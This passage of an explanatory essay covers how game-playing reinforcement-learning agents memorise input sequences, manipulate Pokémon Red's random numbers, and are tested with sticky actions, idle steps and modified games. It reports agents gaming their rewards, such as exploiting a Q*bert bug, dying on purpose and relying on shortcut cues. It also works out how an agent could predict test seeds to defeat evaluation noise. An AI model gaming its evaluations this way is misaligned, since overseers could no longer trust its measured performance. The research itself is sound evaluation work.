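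Pleines and colleagues raise this only as a possibility and report no agent that did it, but it is plausible. In the 2025 setup, the agent chooses one of seven buttons every 24 frames, holding it for 8 frames and releasing it for 16. It can't time a press to the exact frame, as a tool-assisted run can, but it doesn't need to, because in the first-generation games even a button with no visible effect can change the result. Three spare decisions give 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations. If an event has a 1 in 100 chance, and each combination acts like an independent random draw, the chance that at least one of them produces the event is about 97 percent.

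The rewards also encourage an early catch. Pleines and colleagues give the agent half a point for each level in its team, up to a total of 22 levels, and less for each level after that. Catching a level 4 Pokémon near the start is therefore worth 2 points, as much as completing a story event.

A memorised catch requires very consistent play, however. PPO picks each action at random, using probabilities that the network sets. Suppose a catch takes 60 decisions, or about 24 seconds. If the agent has a 99.9 percent chance of making the intended press at each decision, it completes the series in 94 percent of episodes. That falls to 55 percent of episodes if the chance is 99 percent, and to 5 percent if it is 95 percent. Many PPO setups add a bonus for varied actions. Pleines and colleagues left it out because it had not helped, so nothing in the training discouraged the agent from settling on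 one exact series.

The same arithmetic rules out a memorised path for the whole game. The 2025 agent reached Cerulean City, the site of the second gym, in 85 percent of episodes and took about 25,300 steps on average. To do that by replaying one path, it would have had to get each press right 99.9994 percent of the time. Pleines and colleagues report that copies of the agent soon diverged because of their random choices. An agent may well replay a short opening and then react to what happens in the rest of the game.

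As a remedy, Pleines and colleagues suggest making a series of random button presses whenever the game resets. The generator would then be in a different state in each episode, and a memorised opening would no longer lead to the same catch. They also suggest using modified versions of the game that vary the starting conditions, since their own agents always began from the same state. They did not test either suggestion.

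According to *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026), a model called Jev finished the game in under a week, with the language model Claude Opus 5 coaching it when it got stuck.

### Does a memorising agent manipulate the generator?

A viewer of Whidden's video credited the AI with discovering manipulation. The earlier definition of manipulation requires choosing inputs for a hidden result in a repeatable way. Whether a memorising agent meets that definition depends on several separate claims.

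Whether the agent's presses affect the draw depends on the game. In *Pokémon Red*, almost any press can shift the numbers. In *Dawn of Sorrow*, an agent would have to do something that uses up random numbers. In *Super Metroid*, an agent that starts each episode inside Ridley's room cannot influence the boss's first attacks.

Because the game is deterministic and starts from a fixed state, a sequence of presses that works once will work again. This also explains why training can exploit what looks like luck. Suppose two ways of walking to the grass look equally good, and a throw normally succeeds one time in three. If the game were truly random, both paths would have the same average reward, and there would be no basis for favouring either. In the deterministic game, one path may catch the Pokémon every time and the other never. The difference looks like luck to a human player, but it repeats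 on every attempt, so training reinforces the path that succeeds.

The definition doesn't require the agent to know how the generator works, since a player can manipulate the drops in *Darkwing Duck* by trial and error. In a TASVideos forum thread, *I'm having trouble grasping RNG manipulation in Pokemon Blue*, a member explains that MrWint, who makes tool-assisted Pokémon runs, has a bot try random combinations of button presses until it gets the result he wants, so these runs have millions of re-records. The bot contains no model of the generator, but players still call what it does manipulation. Training by reward is a similar search with a less specific goal, since MrWint tells the bot which result to look for, while the agent receives only points.

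The weakest part of the claim that such an agent manipulates the game's random numbers is that it makes its button presses because of their result. An agent that always walks the same way will always meet the same Pokémon, whether or not the meeting influenced its route. If it would have walked that way anyway, it was consistently lucky and didn't manipulate anything. The claim holds only if training would have settled on different presses had the throw failed. Repeating a successful catch can't settle this, because the same episode would repeat under either explanation.

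"Manipulation" arguably implies intent, which an agent trained only on points may lack. In practice, the difference is that Acmlm's program for *Dragon Warrior* could calculate the right frame from any starting values, while the memorising agent has learned the answer for only one starting state and has to learn again if that state changes. "Unknowing manipulation" is a fair name for what the agent does, provided that the presses are in its sequence because of the result they produce.

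### Changing one early input

An experimenter can test most of this with a small change. Replaying the agent's presses without the network would not help, because in a deterministic game the replay gives the same score for any policy. Something has to be different from the episodes the agent trained on:

1. Stop the training, so that the network no longer changes, and count how often the agent gets the result from its usual start, such as a catch with the first ball.
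2. Start again and change one early input that should make no visible difference, such as pressing B when there is nothing to cancel. Then let the network play on as normal.
3. Repeat this with different small changes, and compare the success rate with the one from the usual start and with the normal chance, which the game's code gives.

If the success rate falls to the normal chance, the gain came from one particular state of the generator. If it stays high, the agent is doing something that helps in general, such as weakening the Pokémon before the throw. A few runs are often enough to tell. If a throw normally works one time in three, the chance that ten altered runs all succeed by luck is about 1 in 59,000.

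The altered press has to affect the random number generator. In *Pokémon Red*, a press that changes the processor's work too little may leave both random bytes unchanged, so the experimenter should check them in the emulator's memory before counting the run.

More seriously, the change may affect more than the catch. As TASVideos points out, nearly everything in the first-generation games is random, including how the townspeople walk about. One extra press can put a townsperson in the agent's way, and a network that has only seen the path clear may get stuck before it reaches the grass. The success rate would then fall for a reason unrelated to the catch.

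To separate the two, the experimenter can leave the agent's presses alone and write new values into the two random bytes just before the throw, when the townspeople are no longer on the screen. The agent then sees exactly what it saw in training up to the moment of the draw. If the catch now fails as often as it would for anyone else, the earlier successes depended on those two bytes. This test doesn't show whether training reinforced the presses because they led to a catch. To find out, the experimenter would have to train several agents from starting states that differ only in those bytes, and see whether they settle on different presses that each lead to a catch.

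## How noise is added to training games, and what it stops

Changing one early input by hand can show whether an agent depends on an exact sequence of inputs. Researchers who train agents on old games can build similar disturbances into every episode by varying the starting position, interfering with the agent's inputs during play, or changing the game itself. Ideally, a memorised sequence then stops working, while an agent that reacts to the screen performs almost as well as before.

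### Varying the start

Many tests begin each episode with a random number of **idle steps**, during which the game receives no input. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* gives 30 as the usual maximum. The pause imitates a human player's delay at the title screen. The effect varies between games, and Machado and colleagues report that idle steps make no difference in *Freeway*.

Other tests use **human starts**, which begin each episode from a position that a person reached in a recorded game. This puts the agent in more varied situations, but the researcher's choice of positions affects the scores. In *Pong*, for example, an agent that starts late in the game can't earn the 21 points available in a full game.

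Both methods randomise only the starting state, so the game is still deterministic once play begins. If there are only 30 possible pauses, an agent that always makes the same choice on the same screens can play only 30 different games. *Shielding Atari Games* uses this to check agents for unsafe behaviour, running each agent from all 30 starts and recording everything it does. A memorising agent could learn 30 paths instead of one. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute, which replays its best sequence of actions so far, still perform well.

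### Interfering with the inputs

With **random action replacement**, the game sometimes receives a random input in place of the one the agent chose. Many agents already replace some of their own actions this way during training, to explore. The replacement can hurt the agent in games where one wrong move is fatal. In *Q\*bert*, for example, the character hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life if it hops off the edge.

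**Random frame skipping** varies how long each input lasts. Agents usually choose an input only once every four or five frames, and the emulator holds that input until the next choice. *Shielding Atari Games* describes a version from the widely used toolkit OpenAI Gym in which each hold lasts three, four or five frames with equal probability. The agent's input always takes effect at once, but the agent can't react to anything until the hold ends.

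**Sticky actions** make the game repeat the previous input, with a set probability, instead of carrying out the new one. The agent can still choose a different input while the old one is repeating. If it is about to reach the edge in *Q\*bert*, it can let go of the joystick shortly before landing, and the old input will probably have stopped by the time it lands. Machado and colleagues contrast this with a random delay, during which the old input continues whatever the agent does.

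Some environments, such as *Minecraft* and *StarCraft*, can keep running while the agent computes its next move. The delay before each move then varies without anyone adding noise. However, the results are hard to reproduce on another computer, and the environment becomes deterministic again if the agent and environment communicate fast enough.

### Changing the game, and five kinds of uncertainty

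Researchers can also add random events to the game. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu did this to four Atari games in *STORI* (2025). In their version of *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks, each hit has a 25 percent chance of leaving the block intact and earning the player nothing. In *Bank Heist*, the robber has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of suddenly moving to another city.

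They sort the uncertainty an agent may face into five types. The last column of this table, added here, shows whether the same inputs from the same start still give the same game, which is what matters for memorisation.

| Type | What is uncertain | Example | Same inputs, same game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the game carries out the chosen input | Random replacement, sticky actions | No |
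| 2.1 | Events that don't depend on the input | A block survives a hit | No |
| 2.2 | The rules, which change during play | The ball becomes partly invisible after 300 steps | Depends on the change |
| 3.1 | How to interpret the picture | The ordinary Atari screen | Yes |
| 3.2 | Information missing from the picture | The ball is hidden over part of the screen | Yes |

Types 3.1 and 3.2 make the game harder to see but no less predictable. A recorded input sequence doesn't use the picture, so hiding the ball would not affect it. The same is true of the *Breakout* example of Type 2.2, because the change comes at a fixed step and affects only what the agent sees. These changes would hurt an agent that reacts to the ball much more than one that replays a recording, but a test for memorisation needs the opposite.

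The table has no type for start-state randomisation because its types describe what happens during play. Type 1 also includes kinds of noise that have rather different effects. Barsainyan and colleagues list sticky actions under Type 1, but their formula for sticky actions and their tests both replace the chosen input with a random one.

### How late a sticky input arrives

Machado and colleagues designed their version of sticky actions to be easy to add without changing the emulator, and to leave the games about as hard as before for agents that don't rely on determinism. The rule applies on every frame, with a usual probability of 0.25:

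- With probability 0.75, the game carries out the agent's current input.
- With probability 0.25, it repeats the input that it carried out on the previous frame.

Suppose the agent has been holding left and now holds right. For right to take effect exactly k frames late, the game has to repeat left k times in a row and then accept the new input. The repeats are independent, so the probability is

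P(k frames late) = 0.25^k × 0.75

| Frames late | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 4.69% |
| 3 | 1.17% |
| 4 or more | 0.39% |

The average delay is a third of a frame (0.25 / 0.75), or less than 6 milliseconds. Once the game has accepted "right", the previous and current inputs match, so further repeats change nothing until the agent switches again. Machado and colleagues print the formula with the two probabilities swapped, as 0.75^k × 0.25. That must be a mistake, because only a quarter of inputs would then arrive on time and the average delay would be three frames.

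An input that lasts only one frame is lost if the game repeats the previous input on that frame, because the agent has moved on to another input by the next frame. An input held for five frames, as in Machado and colleagues' experiments, is lost only if the game repeats the previous input five times in a row, which happens about once in 1,000 tries.

### How long a memorised sequence survives

A recorded sequence plays back exactly only if every change of input arrives on time. Each change has a 0.75 probability of arriving on time, so a sequence with n changes plays back exactly with probability 0.75^n.

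| Changes of input | Chance that all arrive on time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 50 | about 1 in 1.8 million |
| 100 | about 3 in 10 trillion |

On average, only three changes arrive on time before one is late. The Brute's sequences are mostly random presses, chosen from 18 inputs every five frames, so nearly every choice changes the input. The first late input therefore comes after about a quarter of a second of play.

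The number of input changes matters more than the length of the sequence. A player who holds right for a minute has changed input only once, and starting late loses a frame or two. Hausknecht and Stone point out that a policy that always chooses the same input isn't affected at all.

Late inputs are also often harmless. A character who starts walking one frame late usually still reaches a ladder, so a sequence can keep much of its score even when some inputs arrive late. The formula is a better guide to sequences that depend on exact timing, including those that manipulate random numbers.

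The memorised catch in *Pokémon Red* would be one of those. A catch that takes 60 decisions, each with a press and a release, contains 120 changes of input. If sticky actions applied on every frame, all 120 would arrive on time about once in a quadrillion attempts. In nearly every other attempt, the random numbers would be different and the ball would work about as often as it normally does.

The noise also has to differ between episodes. Sticky actions normally come from a pseudorandom generator too, so that other researchers can reproduce the results. If a test restarted that generator from the same seed for every episode, the repeated actions would always fall on the same frames, and an agent could memorise a sequence that allowed for them.

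### How one late input changes later draws

In a game whose random number generator advances only when the game draws a number, a single lost input can shift every later draw. Suppose such a game uses Pokémon's formula and critical-hit check. The next outputs are 21,105, 12,720 and 36,418, and only 12,720 gives a critical hit. A player following a memorised sequence swings a weapon once at nothing to use up 21,105, then attacks with 12,720. If the first swing is lost, the attack draws 21,105 and isn't a critical hit.

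If the swing was a one-frame press and a sticky action replaced it, the attack draws 21,105 and isn't critical. The next draw gets 12,720, and the one after that gets 36,418. Each event receives the number intended for the one before it, just as one missing corpse name put the *NetHack* team's predictions off by one. This lasts until something else changes the number of draws, and even then the sequence is unlikely to line up again.

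In *Pokémon Red*, a late button press can change every later random number without removing a draw, because it can shift when the game reads the processor's counter.

Generators that advance once per frame, as many Atari ones do, are less sensitive to a late press. The press changes the draw that it triggers but not how the generator advances, so later draws at fixed times can stay the same unless the changed result affects what happens next. It often does, for instance if an enemy survives that would otherwise have died, or if the game draws extra numbers for the new situation.

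### The Brute with and without sticky actions

Machado and colleagues tested sticky actions, with a repeat probability of 0.25, on the Brute, Sarsa(λ) and DQN in the same five Atari games they had used without noise. The set-up was otherwise the same. They ran the Brute and Sarsa(λ) 24 times each and DQN five times.

With noise, the same action can have several outcomes, so a slightly adapted version of the Brute counts how often each outcome has occurred and estimates the probabilities from those counts.

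The table shows the scores with sticky actions and, in brackets, the change from the deterministic games.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 308 (−96%) | 3,411 (−18%) | 3,123 (−11%) |
| *Beam Rider* | 428 (−62%) | 1,851 (−12%) | 4,552 (−3%) |
| *Freeway* | 0.0 (−100%) | 31.8 (−1%) | 31.6 (−2%) |
| *Seaquest* | 81 (−87%) | 1,204 (−10%) | 1,431 (+2%) |
| *Space Invaders* | 148 (−90%) | 583 (−19%) | 687 (+2%) |

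The Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in *Asterix* and from 1,432 to 148 in *Space Invaders*, the two games where it had scored about twice as much as DQN. DQN now scored about ten times as much as the Brute in *Asterix* and nearly five times as much in *Space Invaders*.

Noise cut the Brute's score to close to what an agent gets by pressing buttons at random. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025) lists 210 points for random play in *Asterix* and 363 in *Beam Rider*. The Brute can improve a path only by returning to a point it has reached before, and with noise the chance of returning to any particular point shrinks exponentially with its distance from the start.

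DQN's results changed little, and its largest change, in *Asterix*, was about the size of the ordinary variation between its five runs. Sarsa(λ) clearly did worse in *Space Invaders*, where its 24 runs varied too little for chance to explain a 19 percent drop. The experiment can't show whether Sarsa(λ) had been benefiting from the deterministic games or whether the noisy version is simply harder to play.

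Machado and colleagues also ran DQN and Sarsa(λ) with sticky actions on 60 games and compared the results with published scores. They found lower scores in only three games, *Breakout*, *Gopher* and *Pong*. In *Breakout* and *Pong*, the player has to get a paddle to a moving ball in time, so a small delay could plausibly matter more there. This comparison is less reliable than the five-game experiment because the earlier results came from different test procedures.

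### Networks evolved with and without noise

The Brute is an extreme case because it memorises by design. Hausknecht and Stone compared ordinary neural networks, which had come to depend on determinism through training. They produced both groups by evolution, which keeps the best-scoring networks and makes altered copies of them. One group evolved in deterministic games, and the other in games with a 0.5 percent chance of a random input on each frame, or about one every 3.3 seconds.

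Hausknecht and Stone then tested both groups on 61 games with three kinds of noise. They were looking for a kind that would lower the memorising networks' scores without affecting the others' scores.

- **Idle steps.** They began each game with 0 to 499 idle frames, up to about eight seconds. The memorising networks' scores changed in every game except *Pitfall*, where they scored zero either way. The networks that had evolved with noise also did much worse, so Hausknecht and Stone considered this method possibly too harsh.
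- **Random replacement.** A 0.5 percent chance of a random input per frame was enough to lower the memorising networks' scores drastically.
- **Random repeats.** Repeating the previous input lowered the memorising networks' scores just as effectively, and had very little effect on the other group.

Random repeats came closest to what they wanted, and Machado and colleagues' sticky actions are the same kind of noise. The result for idle steps is a little surprising, since a pause leaves the agent in full control. However, the networks evolved with noise still started every game from the same position, so the noise prepared them for small departures from a familiar path, but perhaps not for an unfamiliar opening.

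The idle-step result also disagrees with Machado and colleagues' remark that a pause does nothing in *Freeway*, one of the games whose score changed. The difference may be due to the longer pause, which was up to 499 frames instead of the usual 30.

Hausknecht and Stone also asked whether a game that randomly replaces an agent's input should report the change to the agent. Reporting it would require a more complicated interface between game and agent, but not reporting it hides information the agent may need. With sticky actions, the game doesn't report the change, so the agent has to judge from the screen whether the game carried out the input it chose.

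### What noise costs an agent that does not memorise

Sticky actions usually lower the scores of other agents somewhat, though there is little evidence on how much. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) compared DQN with Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, with and without sticky actions. The noise typically reduced both agents' scores, but Rainbow still beat DQN. In *Space Invaders*, Rainbow seemed to do better with the noise.

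Agents' rankings may change with the test settings. In *Seaquest*, the agent C51 led by a wide margin under the original papers' settings. Under Dopamine's settings, which include sticky actions, another agent, IQN, appeared to lead from early on. The two sets of settings also differ in other ways, such as whether an episode ends when the agent loses a life, so sticky actions may not be the reason for the change.

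Clark and colleagues tested a newer agent, which adds six improvements to Rainbow, on five games with and without sticky actions. An earlier version of their paper reports small differences in two of the games, *Name This Game* and *Phoenix*. They trained only one agent without the noise and advise caution about that result, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much sticky actions hurt performance.

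Their measurements for random replacement are more informative. They trained agents on *Phoenix*, a shooting game where the player must dodge many projectiles, and then made a small share of the inputs random during testing.

| Random inputs during testing | Average score in *Phoenix* |
|---|---|
| None | 330,000 |
| 1% | 194,000 |
| 3% | 94,000 |

Replacing one input in a hundred with a random one lowered the agents' scores by 41 percent, even though they had trained with sticky actions. The drop isn't good evidence of memorisation, because a single wrong move among the projectiles can end the game for any player. A researcher using random replacement to detect memorising agents would need to know how much it lowers the score of an agent that reacts well to the screen in the same game.

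Barsainyan and colleagues used even stronger noise. They tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two agents that learn to predict what the game will do next and practise on their own predictions. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, on the same version of the game it was later tested on. These are the average scores in *Breakout* over three training runs.

| Version of *Breakout* | DreamerV3 | STORM |
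|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.7 | 24.2 |
| 30% of inputs replaced at random | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Blocks survive 25% of hits | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| Ball partly hidden throughout | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| Ball partly hidden after 300 steps | 14.9 | 20.5 |

DreamerV3's score in unmodified *Breakout* varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 42 points) that its average of 60.7 is unreliable, so STORM's result is more useful. STORM lost 62 percent of its score when the game replaced 30 percent of its inputs, even though it had trained with that noise. A wrong move in *Breakout* can lose the ball at once. Both agents lost less in *Boxing*, where several of the 18 inputs do similar things and a player can back away and recover after a bad move.

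Most of STORM's drop in score with the surviving blocks came from the new rule rather than from worse play. If a quarter of all hits earn nothing, a player who hits as many blocks as before would score a quarter less, or about 18 points. STORM scored 16.4.

### What Atari tests use now

Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the Arcade Learning Environment and recommend using them with a probability of 0.25 in both training and testing. Castro and colleagues turned them on by default in Dopamine, a set of programs for training and comparing agents. Clark and colleagues also used them by default for their 2025 results on 60 games.

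The practice isn't universal. OpenAI Gym adopted random frame skipping instead. Barsainyan and colleagues describe the Atari games as deterministic or nearly so and list sticky actions among the environment's adjustable settings, so a researcher can run the games without them. The original results for DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN all come from games without sticky actions, so a newer agent that scores slightly lower than one of these may have faced a harder test.

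## What added noise does not stop

Sticky actions nearly wiped out the scores of the Brute, the program that replays its best input sequence. Machado and colleagues claim only that sticky actions can tell memorised play from more robust play, and even that depends on what kind of noise a test uses and where the noise comes from. A good score under noise also doesn't show that an agent is playing the game as intended, because an agent can react to the game and still play it in unintended ways.

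A good result under noise still has some value. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that beat the human baseline with sticky actions on during both training and testing. Its results differed with and without the noise. The paper suggests that this is mostly because one part of the agent learns from a record of the inputs it chose, and the record is wrong whenever the game repeats an old input instead. A drop in score under noise therefore does not prove memorisation.

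### Random starts and the Q*bert bug

Idle steps leave the game deterministic once play begins, so the Brute can still learn a path for each of the 30 possible pauses. In Machado and colleagues' experiments, each agent played 50 million frames, or about 2,800 five-minute episodes, which is about 93 episodes for each of the 30 starts. With its training divided this way, the Brute would find worse paths, but each would still work whenever its start came up again.

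Machado and colleagues give *Q\*bert* as a game where this matters, because an agent can exploit a bug there with a perfectly timed series of inputs. They don't describe the bug, but Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) documented one in the same game in *Back to Basics*. They trained neural networks by a simple form of evolution. In each round, their program made 798 slightly altered copies of a network, had each play one game, and moved the network towards the 50 best copies. Every game began with up to 30 idle steps.

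One of the networks completed the first level of *Q\*bert* and then hopped around, apparently at random. The platforms started to blink instead of the game moving on to the second level, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories from researchers, the game's original developers had not known about the bug either, although they had worked on a different version.

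The network triggered the bug in 8 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions. Random starts made the trick unreliable, but the network still had the highest average score, at 263,242 points. The next best network averaged 16,673.

A random pause may change very little. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list results for twelve *Q\*bert* networks, each tested on 30 games with random pauses. For nine of them, the score was identical in all 30 games.

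### Timing a press under sticky actions

Sticky actions ruin a recorded sequence because its remaining inputs stay the same after one arrives late. An agent that knows the generator's state can adjust its later inputs, so the noise handicaps it only modestly.

Suppose a generator advances once per frame, and an attack started on one particular frame will be a critical hit. The agent knows this and holds the attack button from that frame on. With the usual repeat probability of 0.25, the press takes effect on time in 75 percent of cases. Otherwise it takes effect on a later frame, where the attack has the ordinary 1 in 16 chance:

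0.75 + 0.25 × 1/16 = 0.766

The agent therefore gets a critical hit about 77 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent without the noise and about 6 percent for a player who knows nothing about the state.

It could do better by looking for two good frames in a row, which come up about once every 256 frames, or 4.3 seconds. A press one frame late would then still succeed, which raises the chance of success to 94 percent.

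When the game is waiting at a menu, an agent that can choose a new input on every frame can avoid late presses by pressing the button for only one frame. If the game repeats the previous input, which was no button, the press doesn't happen, and the agent tries again at the next good frame. This takes 1.33 tries on average, and every attack that goes through is a critical hit. Atari agents usually hold each input for four or five frames, so they can't do this.

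Sticky actions are even less of an obstacle when the generator advances only on a draw. If a sticky action replaces the swing that was meant to use up an unwanted number, the generator does not advance, so an agent that knows its state can see this and swing again.

Other kinds of noise have similar limits. Replacing 0.5 percent of inputs at random, as in Hausknecht and Stone's tests, spoils about one timed press in 200. With random frame skipping, the agent can't choose which frame its next decision falls on, but it can check the state at each decision and wait for a good frame. For a 1 in 16 event, the wait averages 15 decisions, or about a second.

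Stronger noise on the inputs is impractical. To reduce the 77 percent to 10 percent, the game would have to repeat the old input 96 percent of the time. Inputs would then arrive 24 frames late on average, and hardly anyone could play.

The chance returns to 1 in 16 only if the generator receives randomness from outside the game. If the game replaced the state with an unpredictable number just before the draw, the agent's knowledge of the old state would be useless. Reseeding less often, as the *NetHack* server did, leaves the agent a short period in which its knowledge of the state still holds. The random button presses that Pleines and colleagues suggest at the start of *Pokémon Red* would stop an agent that relies on a memorised opening, but not one that works out the state afterwards.

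The 77 percent is a calculation, since Machado and colleagues did not test this kind of agent. Agents that see only the last four frames usually can't tell the machine's state. An agent that reads the console's memory might, because, according to Machado and colleagues, the memory and the joystick inputs are enough to predict what the machine will do next.

### Predicting the noise

Sticky actions normally come from a pseudorandom generator too, so an agent that works out that generator's seed knows in advance which inputs the game will repeat. It can then press only on frames when the input will go through, which raises the 77 percent to 100.

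If the agent can see on the screen how late each change of input arrived, it learns an average of about 1.08 bits about the seed from each change. An agent that also knows the formula would need about 39 changes to identify a 32-bit seed with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. At one change every four frames, that takes 2.6 seconds.

Test designers often use far fewer seeds so that others can reproduce their results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on modified Atari games with seeds 0, 1 and 2. About ten changes of input would be enough to tell three known seeds apart. The agents could not use this, because their networks had finished learning and did no calculations about seeds. An agent that can write and run programs could, as the bandit agent that searched 200,000 seeds demonstrated.

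Testers can keep results reproducible by using a large, unpredictable seed, hiding it from the agent during the run, and publishing it afterward.

### Coming to depend on the noise

Agents can also learn to rely on noise. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulations with different amounts of noise, then ran the controllers on the real robot. The behaviour carried over best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. When the simulation had too much noise, evolution could produce controllers that depended on noise the real robot didn't have.

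Something similar may happen in Atari games. Machado and colleagues note that agents that make occasional random presses tend to score higher than agents that always choose the input they rate best. This is likely because a random press frees an agent stuck repeating the same moves. An agent trained with sticky actions could learn to rely on a repeated input in the same way. Researchers can check this by testing the agent with and without the noise.

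### Searching without noise, then training with it

An agent can also use determinism during training and still pass a noisy test. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, describe a family of programs called Go-Explore that does this in two phases. The first phase resembles a tool-assisted search:

1. The program keeps an archive of places it has reached in the game, each with a savestate and the inputs that led there. To decide whether two frames show the same place, it shrinks them to small, coarse grey pictures and compares those.
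2. It picks a place from the archive, preferring ones it has seldom explored from, and loads the savestate.
3. It makes 100 random choices of input, keeping the previous input 95 percent of the time so that the character moves consistently.
4. It adds any new places to the archive. If it has reached a known place with a better score or by a shorter path, it replaces the old entry.

The first phase produces recorded input sequences that noise would break, so the second phase trains a neural network with sticky actions turned on. Training starts near the end of a recording. Each time the network scores at least as well from the starting point as the recording did, that point moves further back, until it reaches the beginning of the game. Ecoffet and colleagues trained each network on ten recordings, each from a separate search.

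They then tested the networks over 1,000 games with both sticky actions and random idle steps. This table compares their results on four of the eleven games with the best earlier results under sticky actions.

| Game | Average human | Best earlier result with noise | Search without noise | Trained network with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
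| *Pitfall* | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| *Venture* | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The network can score higher than the recordings because training refines them and combines the best parts of several. In *Gravitar* it scored little more than half as much as the search, so some of what the search found did not work once noise was added.

In another version, Ecoffet and colleagues gave the search the game features that mattered, such as the room number, the character's position and the keys it was carrying. The resulting networks averaged 1,731,645 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, more than the human record of 1.2 million.

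Researchers dispute whether these scores are comparable with those of other agents. Machado and colleagues recommend using sticky actions in training as well as testing, and scoring an agent on how it plays while it is learning. Go-Explore does neither. Its search relies on returning to an exact state, which noise is supposed to prevent, while the agents it competes with had to explore the noisy game from the start. Uber, where Go-Explore began, later added a section on stochasticity to its announcement to explain how the results related to other versions of the benchmark.

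Ecoffet and colleagues reply that the final test is fully noisy. They add that researchers train most agents in simulators, which can save and restore their state, and that giving up this ability would slow learning for no practical benefit. They also built a version that never loads a savestate. It trains a network to return to places in the archive by playing, so it can learn in the noisy game throughout. With the same kind of information about the game, it averaged 97,728 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 in *Pitfall*, well above the earlier results.

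The Go-Explore paper objects that Agent57, a rival program that reached human level on all the standard Atari games at about the same time, was tested without sticky actions. Go-Explore still scored higher in seven of the eleven games.

The two sides mostly answer different questions. The noisy test fairly measures how well the finished network plays, but it is a poor way to compare learning methods when only one of them could use savestates. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the version with savestates scored about 18 times as much as the one without, although the two also trained for different lengths of time.

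The second phase does filter out some luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway and could use a distant overpass. A search with savestates will probably find a lucky way straight through the traffic and prefer it because it is shorter. No network can learn to repeat that crossing reliably if the cars move differently each time, so the second phase fails. The version without savestates would have trouble crossing the road, so it would be more likely to learn to use the overpass.

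This may be what happens to the *Q\*bert* bug. Go-Explore's search scored 999,975 in that game without noise, while the best earlier result that Ecoffet and colleagues found under sticky actions was 26,172. The comparison is only suggestive, because they did not say how the search scored its points and did not train a network with noise on this game.

### Shortcuts that have nothing to do with luck

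An agent can react to the screen at every step and still play in ways the game's designers did not intend. The version of Go-Explore that plays without savestates learned to lose lives on purpose in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent loses no points when it dies, and dying can be the quickest way past a hazard or back to a room's entrance. Sticky actions don't prevent this because it doesn't require exact timing. Ecoffet and colleagues ended each episode at the first death, because a bug in the Atari platform kept the agent from reaching the next level on its last life.

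Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a similar trick in *Q\*bert*. One network waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it were enough to earn back the lost life. The network kept repeating this instead of finishing the level. The researchers trained it without sticky actions, but a trick that depends on where the enemy is should still work when an input is occasionally late.

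Blüml and colleagues looked for shortcuts by making games easier. HackAtari, their collection of modified Atari games, changes values in the console's memory while the game runs. In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down. In the modified version, it stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which should make no difference to a player who watches the ball.

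The tested agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions at the usual 25 percent. One of them, IMPALA, has a more complex neural network than the others. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores, first on the original game and then on the modified one.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
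| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Frostbite*: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| *Boxing*: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| *Star Gunner*: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

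In *Pong*, DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15. Blüml and colleagues explain that agents learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, because the two are nearly always at the same height. Sticky actions affect only the agent's own inputs, so the opponent's paddle indicates the ball's height just as reliably during noisy training.

About 130 people played the games to check that the changes made them easier. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and a modified version for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the modified version in 13 of the 15 games. They were slightly lower in *Bank Heist*, where the modified version adds police cars, and more clearly lower in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changes the maze. IMPALA, which held up best among the ordinary neural networks, still lost more than half its score in 10 of the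 15 games.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The evidence is strongest in *Pong*, where the researchers can name the shortcut. The evidence from *Kangaroo* is also fairly clear. The player is supposed to reach a baby kangaroo, but the agents tended to earn points by fighting monkeys instead, and they scored almost nothing without the monkeys.

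The colour changes are weaker evidence. An agent that has only seen its boxer in one colour may have learned to box properly but fail to recognise its boxer in another. People have years of experience with objects that change colour. Some agents also did much better on a modified game, as DQN and IMPALA did in *Star Gunner*.

### The methods compared

This table assumes that the agent cannot predict the added noise. The seed column refers to the game's own random number generator. The last two rows are changes to the game rather than noise on the inputs or the start.

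| Method | Fixed sequences | Timed presses by an agent that knows the state | Working out the game's seed | Shortcuts unrelated to luck |
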